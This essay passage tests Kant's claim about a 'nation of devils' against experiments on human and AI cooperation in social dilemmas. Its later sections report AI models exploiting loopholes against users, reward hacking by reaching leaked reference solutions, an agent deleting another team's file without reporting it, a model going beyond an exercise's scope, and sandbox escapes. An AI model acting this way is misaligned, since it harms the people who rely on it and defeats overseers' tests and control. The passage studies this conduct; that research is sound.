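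Errors at these rates matter a great deal when both partners have to avoid them. If two people intend to cooperate for four rounds and each makes the wrong move 7.1% of the time, they have about a 55% chance of finishing without an error. If each makes the wrong move 2.8% of the time, the chance is about 80%.

Some of these errors may have been deliberate. A player who defected after mutual cooperation immediately gained 2 points, and the choice alone doesn't show whether he had lost concentration or defected on purpose to gain the points. Proto and colleagues call such a defection an error because it didn't fit any of the strategies they identified and probably left the player worse off.

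A player could understand that cooperation benefited them and still fail to keep it up. The experiments suggest that self-control would matter at least as much as understanding for Kant's devils.

### Mixed company

A nation contains people of every level of ability, so the Heidelberg experiment also included mixed groups. Over the first 20 partnerships, these groups cooperated about 22 percentage points more than lower scorers grouped separately, and about 10 points less than higher scorers grouped separately. Average earnings were higher with mixing, though the lower scorers earned more and the higher scorers earned less.

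The lower scorers seem to have learned from their higher-scoring partners. Always defecting best described 29% of their play when they were among themselves, but only 13% in mixed groups. Higher scorers were less likely to cooperate with someone who had just defected when they played in mixed groups than when they played among themselves.

To explain this harshness, Proto and colleagues built a model in which players gradually adopt whichever strategy earns more. The three strategies are constant defection, permanent retaliation after one defection, and copying the partner's last move (tit-for-tat). When errors are very rare, tit-for-tat does well because it lets partners recover from an error. As errors become more common, forgiveness earns less, and the harsher strategies spread. With enough errors, only constant defection survives. So a population that often makes errors may become less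 forgiving even if nobody in it becomes more selfish.

The more intelligent players showed little sign of exploiting the others. In the mixed sessions at Warwick, the gap in earnings between higher and lower scorers had narrowed by the end.

People may cooperate less when they know how intelligent their partners are. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that revealing players' intelligence made cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma harder, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less intelligent. Devils who knew one another's intelligence might have the same trouble. An intelligent devil would expect a less intelligent one to misunderstand an agreement, and might break it first to protect himself.

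### Does thinking make people selfish?

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak made the well-known argument that people in one-off games give spontaneously and become greedy when they take time to calculate, which seems to suggest that more intelligent people would cooperate less. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Registered Replication Report* (2017). People who benefit from cooperating in daily life develop a habit of it, but in a single anonymous game the habit loses them money, and anyone who thinks for long enough will notice.

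In the experiment, groups of four played a public goods game. Each person had $4 to keep or contribute, and every dollar contributed paid 50 cents to each member of the group. Some participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Among those who followed the timing rule, the people who had to decide quickly contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money.

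However, about half the people told to hurry missed the deadline, and Rand and his colleagues left them out of the analysis. Suppose half of all participants decide in 5 seconds and give $3, and the other half take 15 seconds and give $1, whatever anyone tells them about timing. Only the generous half will meet the deadline, so with the others left out, the hurried group will average $3. Everyone can obey an instruction to wait, so the other group will average $2. The experimenter would find a $1 difference even though hurrying changed nobody's decision.

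Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, and Rand advised them on the design. When they counted everyone, those told to hurry contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those told to wait. By the same calculation, those told to hurry in the original experiment had contributed 8.6 points more. When Bouwmeester and colleagues left out the people who broke the time limits, those told to hurry contributed about 10 points more, as would happen if slow deciders were simply less generous.

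This is strong evidence against the original experiment, but weaker evidence against the underlying idea. Two-thirds of the people told to hurry still took too long, so the replication mostly measured the effect of the instructions and could have missed an effect on those who did rush. Rand's own 2016 review of 51 studies found that intuition increased cooperation in games where defecting always pays more, although the results varied widely.

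How long people take to decide when nobody hurries them is not much help either. The economists Goeschl and Lohse warn that evidence from response times can mislead. In *Giving is a question of time*, by Lohse, Goeschl and Diederich, more than 3,400 members of the public decided whether to contribute to a real public good, and those who contributed took 40% longer than those who didn't. At Warwick, by contrast, the higher scorers cooperated faster than they defected because cooperation had become their routine, so a quick decision may show only that the person has made it many times before.

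### What pays depends on the rules

Time to think and intelligence are different, but both could help a person see which choice earns more. That choice is to keep the money in a one-off game with strangers, but to cooperate in a repeated game when another round is likely. So the Warwick result could still hold even if Rand and his colleagues are right about hurried decisions.

Proto and colleagues tested this explanation at Warwick by cutting the chance of another round from 75% to 50%, which shortened the average partnership from four rounds to two. By the same arithmetic as before, cooperating was now worth the risk only if a player expected about two partners in five to cooperate, instead of one in six. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers, where it rose. The researchers treated that session as an anomaly, which is reasonable but makes their result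 look neater than it was.

By the last five partnerships, 60% of the higher scorers and 77% of the lower scorers always defected. Both groups had reason to defect. Among the lower scorers, always defecting earned the most, nearly 28 points a round compared with 25 for starting with cooperation. Among the higher scorers, the two approaches earned about the same. The students who had cooperated so well under one rule were clearly not committed to cooperation for its own sake.

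The advantage of intelligence also disappeared when there was no temptation to resist. In the stag hunt, two players each get 48 points if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Once both are hunting the stag, neither can gain by switching, even for a single round. Both groups soon settled on hunting the stag and kept doing so. Higher scorers did better in the prisoner's dilemma and in another game where players also had to weigh a gain now against a larger loss later.

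If this applies outside the laboratory, how much understanding the devils need depends partly on their laws. They need foresight and steadiness if a law relies on cheats eventually losing other people's trust, but much less of either if a contract makes cheating unprofitable at once. A good legislator could therefore govern devils who are not very intelligent.

More foresight can even undermine cooperation if players reason backwards from a known end. Proto and colleagues cite earlier research on the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both gain if they keep passing for a while, but theory predicts that the first player will take the larger share at once. People who were better at backward reasoning came closer to doing this.

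In a one-off trust game, one player sends money to another, who is free to keep it. People with higher IQ scores sent more, and as receivers they gave back more to generous senders and less to stingy ones. This does not fit the idea that intelligent people simply work out what benefits them, because a devil would have given back nothing to either kind of sender. Intelligent people apparently have some motives that devils lack, so they are an imperfect guide to how intelligent devils would behave.

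### Finding a way round the rule

Intelligence might also help people cheat. Collins quotes a suspicion that defection, which requires trickery and deception, is "better served by intelligence than cooperation". He replies with Jones's finding about SAT scores, but that finding comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which offer little scope for trickery because each player learns exactly what his partner did.

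The Warwick game also offered very little reward for cheating. A defector gained 2 points, and if his partner retaliated for the rest of the partnership, he lost 69 on average. He would have come out ahead only if his partner noticed less than about 3% of the time. In the public goods game with seven players, a free rider gained 15.4 tokens and lost 12 in every later round. With the same 75% chance of another round, he would come out ahead if the others noticed less than about 43% of the time, which a moderately clever cheat might manage.

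Tax returns make it hard to tell whether more able people evade rules more. A rich man may pay little tax because he is clever or because he has good accountants. Opportunity matters too, since a plumber paid in cash can leave a job out of his books, while a clerk can't hide wages that her employer reports. A fair comparison needs people with similar incomes from similar sources and the same access to advice. Criminal records have a different flaw, because if able fraudsters avoid conviction more often, the ones in prison will be less able on average than fraudsters in general.

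Laboratory cheating tasks avoid these problems because wealth and accountants give participants no advantage. In a common version, participants roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't identify individual liars, but honest reports from a large group should average 3.5, so they can compare the averages of people with higher and lower test scores.

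But the die task measures only whether people are willing to cheat, since anyone can see how to lie about a die roll. Exploiting a loophole also requires finding it, as the household that billed the repair fund for sweeping its own drive had to do. To test that ability, an experimenter would have to write a rule with a gap that only some people would notice, then record separately who noticed it and who used it. The two numbers could differ a good deal among people, because someone may notice a loophole and decide that using it would be wrong, whereas a devil would use every loophole he found that benefited him.

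## Do more capable AI systems cooperate under well-designed rules?

People are imperfect stand-ins for Kant's devils because anger, habit and a sense of fairness affect their choices in experiments. AI language models may be closer, since a researcher can tell a model to consider only its own points. The researcher can then put the model in a social dilemma and change the rules or swap in a more capable model. In early experiments, models that reasoned for longer cooperated less, which seemed to suggest that intelligence hinders cooperation.

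### Models that think before they give

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o in a one-off public goods game. Four players each have 100 points and can contribute all or none of them. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally, so a player gets back only 50 of the 100 points he contributes. Each player ends with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

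GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered straight away. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in only 33%. Five or six steps produced most of the drop. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

Li and Shirado found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1 contributed in 20% of trials. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in every trial, but its reasoning version contributed in only 2%. DeepSeek's V3 contributed in 23%, and the company's reasoning model, R1, never did. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a much smaller drop, from 99% without extended reasoning to 93% with it.

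A player in this game earns more by keeping the points, whatever the others do, so an intelligent devil should keep them. The drop therefore doesn't show that reasoning made GPT-4o worse at the game, though reasoning may have made it more selfish. Li and Shirado had not told the model to maximise its own points, but in one trial its last reasoning step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

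Groups of four models also played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. (These figures seem to be the group's total gain over everyone keeping all their points, and that gain can't exceed 4,000.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players whose contributions it exploited, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

The rules gave o1 little reason to cooperate, so earning so little when playing with copies of itself was less foolish than it looks. The first prompt said only that future interaction was uncertain, and players could punish a free rider only by withholding their own points, which hurt the contributors too. The game had no constitution, whereas Kant claimed that devils would keep order under a good one.

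Reasoning also made OpenAI's model less willing to enforce norms. In another game, a player could give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who had robbed a third player. A devil would never do this, because he gets nothing for it. GPT-4o did it in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. This was not a general pattern, since DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished the robber slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

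### Choosing whether to live under sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models something closer to a constitution. They adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which participants chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds and made this choice in each one. The prompts explained the rules but did not give the models a goal.

In the table, a player is a free rider in any round where they contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The comparison with people is rough because some of the human figures come only from the final rounds.

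| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk's experiment) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| *Traditional models* | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | Over 99% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
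| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The traditional models contributed more than the reasoning models, but not every model fit the rest of the pattern. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the sanctioning group and never free-rode, but it contributed about 10 tokens whatever happened, so it probably wasn't responding to the sanctions. GPT-4o mini avoided the sanctioning group in two rounds out of five and contributed generously anyway. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

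People mostly enforced cooperation by punishing, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward moves one token from one player to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the offender. By the game's formula, o3-mini's contributions at high effort should have brought each player about 47.5 tokens a round. It earned 37, apparently because punishment destroyed the difference. That is less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

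In one of its explanations, o1-mini wrote that its best strategy in the group without sanctions was to free-ride, because that group had no way to enforce cooperation. This was true of that group, but o1-mini could have joined the one with sanctions. Still, a selfish model playing with six copies of itself might reasonably expect that nobody in the other group would give up any of their own payoff to impose sanctions, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

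### Capability or training?

Developers have since replaced all these models, and the newer ones have not consistently become more selfish with greater capability. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models, but rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models.

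The last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma helps to distinguish selfish from unselfish cooperation, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In this version, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. Against an opponent who copies the player's last move, cooperating throughout earns 30 points, defecting throughout earns 14, and defecting only at the end earns 32. Google's Gemini 3 Pro played much as Kant's devil would, cooperating in 87% of first rounds and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, giving up the extra 2 points. Its training may have made it value cooperation for its own sake, although Affonso can't rule out that it didn't reason backwards from the end.

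Smaller models may take into account that a game has an end without working out what follows from it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of models from Alibaba. These models cooperated more in a game with no fixed end than in one with a known end, but they did not defect in the last round.

When a model has no stated goal, its cooperation reflects both its understanding and the tendencies it acquired in training. Kant's claim concerns beings whose goal is already fixed, so to test it, a researcher has to tell the models to be selfish and then see how changing the rules affects their behaviour.

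### Four mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played every possible match-up, including against themselves, three times each.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, the AI systems played two games in which the temptation to act selfishly takes more steps to see. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. When both charge 5, either can earn 6 by cutting his price to 4, and the same reasoning favours further cuts until both charge 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to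 a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. If the investor pays in, each gets 10 points when the partner shares, but the partner gets 20 by keeping everything. If the investor holds back and the partner doesn't share, each gets 4.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four cooperation mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In the trust game, a partner who keeps everything gains 10 points at once. If the investor never trusts him again, he loses 6 in each later round. He can expect four more rounds, so he gives up 24 points to gain 10.
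- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see the new partner's recent record, so someone who cheats one partner can expect later ones to defect against him. A fuller version of the record also shows what past partners had done before.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. In the three-player public goods game, each gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free rider gets 2. A mediator that contributes only if all three delegate leaves anyone who decides for himself with at most 1 point.
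- **Contract.** Players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does. Withholding in the same public goods game gains a player half a point. If the contract makes anyone who withholds pay 1 point, split between the other two, he ends up half a point worse off than if he had contributed.

For mediation and contracts, the experimenters fixed only the format. Each model drafted a proposal, all the players voted on the drafts, and the winning draft went into the game. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

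### What selfish players could achieve

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any one-off game in which some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium, as universal cooperation is better than universal defection in a social dilemma. Under mediation or a contract, selfish players can reach the payoffs of the better outcome through a pattern of play that no player would gain by abandoning at any point. The same holds for repetition and the fuller version of reputation, provided that another round is likely enough.

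The proof extends the threat that keeps two players cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player does their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, the players return to the original equilibrium. With a contract, the players agree on payments large enough to make each player's part the best choice whatever the others do. If a different contract wins the vote, the players refuse to sign it.

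Kant wrote that the problem of setting up a state is soluble, which is weaker than saying that devils would solve it. The theorem proves something comparable for a class of simple games, but it doesn't guarantee that the players will escape universal defection. Experiments are needed to find out whether intelligent players do.

### What the models did

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0% is what they would have earned if everyone had defected, and 100% is what they would have earned if everyone had cooperated. The figures for the separate games are calculated from the average payoffs in each.

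| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation (simple record) | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation (fuller record) | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

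With no mechanism, the newer models almost always defected when told to maximise their own points, whether or not they used reasoning. This differs from the earlier experiments, which had suggested that reasoning made models selfish. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game.

GPT-4o also gained the least from having a mediator, achieving 24% of the possible gain, compared with 76% for GPT-5.2 and more than 85% for Claude and both versions of Gemini. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best and then chose partly at random, to "stay unpredictable". The newer models cooperated less than GPT-4o without rules but much more with them, as Kant's parenthesis about understanding would lead us to expect. But the comparison involves only a few models, which differ in much besides capability.

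Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. Reputation was at most about half as effective as repetition, although in theory the fuller record can also support full cooperation. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. A higher chance of another round should make a good reputation more valuable, but in the prisoner's dilemma it tended to accompany less cooperation. More capable models had no clear advantage here either, since the small Qwen model earned the most.

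Too much information may be part of the problem, because the fuller record did worse than the simple one. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports a related effect in repeated games. Meta's Llama 4 Scout cooperated 54% of the time in a trust game when it could see one past round, but only 7% when it could see 40. The effect was far from universal, and an older Llama model cooperated almost every time in a public goods game however much it remembered. The finding suggests that publishing everyone's full record might be a poor substitute for a court in a nation of devils.

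Contracts worked so well partly because a single good draft was usually enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed would have made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did. But the gains were not always shared fairly. Under contracts in that game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had cooperated, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied widely between runs, but they show that a binding agreement can raise the total while leaving one signatory worse off.

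Tewolde and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons that players gave for their choices. Under the mechanisms, the most common reasons were maximising one's own points and finding a stable strategy, while arguments from fairness or social norms were rare. These stated reasons may not be what produced the choices, but if they are, the players cooperated mostly out of self-interest, as Kant's devils would.

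### When only the successful survive

A model that cooperates out of habit may disappear once users start replacing it with models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increasing the share of those that earned above average. With no mechanism, the gains from cooperation fell from 7% to 2%. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, they rose to 99% or 100%. Selection favoured cooperation because these rules made failing to cooperate unprofitable, so the models that handled the rules badly died out. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this test for reputation.

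A later experiment shows how much this depends on the rules and on whom the players are compared with. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players contributed to a common fund over ten rounds. Each began with 40 units, and if the fund fell short of 120, they all risked losing whatever they had kept. Players in the same group face the same risk, so whoever contributes least has the highest expected earnings, even if that makes the fund fall short. Selection within a single group of six therefore favoured the lowest contributor. At a 90% risk of loss, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of a model chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection instead favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, as long as the risk was at least moderate.

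Devils who cared only about outranking their neighbours would behave like the models in the single group. A contract can deal with this if it gives the free rider's charge to the other players. In the three-player public goods game with the 1-point charge, a lone free rider ends with 1 point and the other two with 1.5 each, so cheating puts him behind them. If the charge went to a treasury instead, all three would end with 1 point. The free rider would still have fewer points than if he had contributed, but if he cared only about his rank, he would have no reason to avoid the charge.

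### Knowing what pays and doing it

Huynh and colleagues used newer models than *CoopEval* did, and found that several of them barely responded to incentives. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk of loss and contributing achieved nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 21 of its 40 units, but gave almost nothing when Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and told it that only its own final payoff mattered. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite changed in the same way. The results therefore depend a good deal on whether researchers tell the models to be purely self-interested, like Kant's devils.

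Even then, most of them did not weigh the size of the risk. At a 10% risk, a group that contributes nothing can expect to keep 36 units each, compared with 20 each if everyone pays a fair share. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite paid about 20 anyway, as they did at a 90% risk, where paying makes sense. Strong aversion to risk could explain this. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately, using the original prompt, which choice had the higher average payoff, both models mostly answered correctly but still played as before. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, once it had a selfish goal, contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

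The lower scorers at Warwick also sometimes failed to do what was profitable, and a contract that made cheating immediately unprofitable might help here too. Huynh and colleagues' game had no contract, so its results don't contradict those of *CoopEval*, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that can explain an incentive will act on it.

One unreliable player can also ruin a scheme that has no margin for error. Groups of only Gemini Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but they contributed exactly 120 units. When a Qwen model that tended to stop contributing in the last round replaced one of the six players, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that habitually contributed more than needed could still reach the target with the same Qwen player.

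### How far does this test Kant's claim?

*CoopEval* is a closer test than the earlier experiments because it combines selfish instructions with rules that reward cooperation. It also bears on who could write a constitution for devils. Models with selfish instructions drafted workable contracts and voted for them, although Kant remarked that only a moral politician would think of a truly republican constitution. But their task was easier than founding a state. The contract's format was provided, the groups had only two or three members, and no model had to give up an office or a privilege to sign.

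The rule that everyone must sign removed another difficulty, because it prevented a majority from imposing a contract on a minority, which the four players did when they exempted themselves and fined the other three. Real laws bind people who voted against them. If every subject had to consent to each law, a state would rarely be able to pass one.

As in Gürerk's experiment, the players could also trust the enforcement completely. The mediator always did what it had announced, and the software collected every payment that a contract required. If the software collected the 1-point charge in the public goods example less than half the time, free riding would again earn more than contributing.

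Everyone also knew the payoffs, nobody could cheat in secret in the repeated games, and there was little room to dispute what an agreement meant. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents negotiate their own contracts in a game of bargaining and movement. Some contracts were written in computer code, while others were in ordinary language and needed interpretation. The latter are closer to real law, but they also give a clever party more to exploit. The agents could reach better cooperative outcomes with contracts than with ordinary trading alone.

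Above all, no player could take over the game, however many points it earned. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes competition for power within a group as missing from current tests of this kind, and adds managers and elections to a public goods game. Hobbes's Foole might well seek the power of a manager, even if an extra half point would hardly interest him.

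## Do more capable AI systems find more ways round the rules?

In the games with contracts and mediators, the software enforced every rule exactly as written, so a selfish model had little to gain by looking for gaps. Real rules are easier to get round. An agent can break a rule, use a loophole in it, or collude with others while obeying it, and each needs a different remedy.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. A penalty can deter plain rule-breaking like this if somebody detects it.

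Penalties for disobedience don't stop an agent from using loopholes. An agent asked for "some" of its gold rings can hand over one, which satisfies the wording of the request but defeats its purpose. Collusion may not involve any questionable act. If two shops' pricing programs each stopped undercutting the other, customers would pay more even though neither program had broken or twisted a rule.

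### One gold ring

The ring example comes from Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They gave models a goal and told them to comply with a user, who then made a request with two possible readings. The more natural reading suited the user, while the other served the model's goal. This is a fair test for Kant's devils because the model's goal is fixed in advance and conflicts with what the user wants.

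In one task, the model held between 10 and 10,000 objects and had to keep as many as possible. In 318 of 480 trials, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object when the user asked for some. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave away one, even when it had 10,000. Alibaba's Qwen models usually gave more, but the larger ones gave fewer than the smaller ones.

A model might hand over one ring because it misinterpreted the request. To check this, Choi and colleagues asked the models separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Every model except three of the smaller ones answered correctly every time. Llama 70B therefore seems to have interpreted the request correctly.

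Another task used rules whose meaning depends on how "and" and "or" are grouped. Suppose the law says that a client pays 30% if he lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and 10% otherwise. The client is an unmarried New Yorker who has donated. He pays 30% if the donation is enough by itself, but 10% if he also has to live in Texas. Choi and colleagues then swapped the two rates, so that a model had to change its reading of the same sentence to keep the lower tax. They did the same with a card game that had ambiguous scoring rules.

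Larger Qwen models exploited these rules more than smaller ones. Among the three commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited them most, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash, then GPT-4o. But the check on understanding is weaker here, because it asked what the other party would prefer. Most models said that a card-game opponent would want them to score fewer points, which is true of any opponent and doesn't show whether the models understood what the rule meant. In the tax task, Llama 70B and the largest Qwen model said more than 90% of the time that the government would prefer the client to pay less. Some models reasoned that high rates can reduce revenue. A model that believes this isn't defeating the government's purpose, so the card game is the better evidence.

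The finding that stronger models exploit more loopholes also has exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguous rules more than any other commercial model, but it generally gave away more than one object. Models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 mostly did not exploit the loopholes, although the larger ones interpreted the requests correctly. No model came close to taking every opportunity in the tax and card tasks.

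The models also did not adjust their answers to the risks the way a devil would. They treated paper clips and sports cars alike. Across 36 stories, whether the request came from a boss or a subordinate made no consistent difference to their answers. In one story, a worker asked to put "some paper" in a printer adds a single sheet. A devil would be more careful with a boss who could sack him. But the experiment gave the models no reason to be careful, since each exchange ended after one answer and nobody could retaliate.

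The experiment records which models used a loophole but not which ones noticed it. A model that hands over ten rings may have missed the loophole, or seen it and chosen not to use it. Loophole use could increase with model size because larger models notice more loopholes, because they are more willing to use them, or both. The models tested are also old by now.

### Passing the test without doing the work

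Later measurements mostly concern reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score on a task without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example from tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

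Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 successful attempts at tasks, most of them in programming. They recorded a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate route and that this bore on its score. Often the agent had found a reference solution that the test's builders had left within reach. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose steeply over several generations of models and then collapsed:

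| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Someone worried about clever devils would expect this rise. Newer models found ways round the rules that older ones had missed. Among the tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, Fable 5 alone committed a violation in 25, and Opus 4.7 alone did so in one.

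The fall is harder to interpret. A model that stops copying the answer may fail the task instead, and failed tasks aren't counted in the percentage. Luo and colleagues looked at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed and found that Fable 5 had committed violations on 24 of them, or 67%, so most of the fall remains. But they don't attribute it to better values, because they hadn't kept the testing conditions the same, and the answers may have been harder to reach in the later runs. Opportunity matters a great deal, since on Terminal-Bench, another set of computing tasks, the violation rate was only 1.5% for Fable 5 and 3% for Fable 5.1.

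Luo and colleagues also tried to repair some of the tasks. In one case they blocked the route that an agent had used, but a second copy of the protected material was still available elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After they removed that copy, no agent reached the material in further attempts. Lawmakers have the same problem when they forbid a particular trick but leave another way to get the same result.

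### Why a better model might cheat less

A capable agent can often do the work honestly. *SpecBench* (2026) evaluated programs written by AI agents on tests the agents could see and on hidden tests of whether the programs met the specification. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general ability increased, though it never disappeared.

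*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) fits this explanation, since more of the models tended to cheat on tasks at the limit of what they could solve. If the explanation is right, a better model cheats less on any given task because it has less need to. This is only partly reassuring, because people give better models harder tasks, and a devil who works honestly because the work is easy may start cheating when it becomes difficult.

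Models differ in training as well as capability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of tasks and never used an exploit, while GPT-4o succeeded at 79.5% and used one 0.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-V3, which has the same origins as R1-Zero but not its extra training by trial and reward, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that training can matter more than capability, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

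Rates of rule-gaming vary widely between settings. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking, with 82.5% in one family of tasks and 16.3% in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted weaknesses and found that how often a model cheats in one setting does not predict how often it will in another. A model's ranking on one test is therefore weak evidence of its general tendency to cheat.

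Rule-makers can also close a loophole by forbidding what it allows, so that using it breaks a rule. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33% of attempts. When the prompt listed the prohibited conduct and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5%. A clear rule with a penalty greatly reduced cheating, much as Bentham would have expected. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than they had without the warning. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt against cheating lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

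### Good conduct and the suspicion of a test

By late 2026 some of the most capable models were among the best behaved in tests. Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. As with cooperation in Affonso's games, the company that made a model seems to be a better predictor of its behaviour than how capable it is.

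Anthropic's own tests also suggest that greater capability does not by itself lead to more evasion. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the model, which it releases under both names with different safeguards, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that, according to the company, Mythos 5.2 is better at finding security flaws but less inclined to escape from its test environment.

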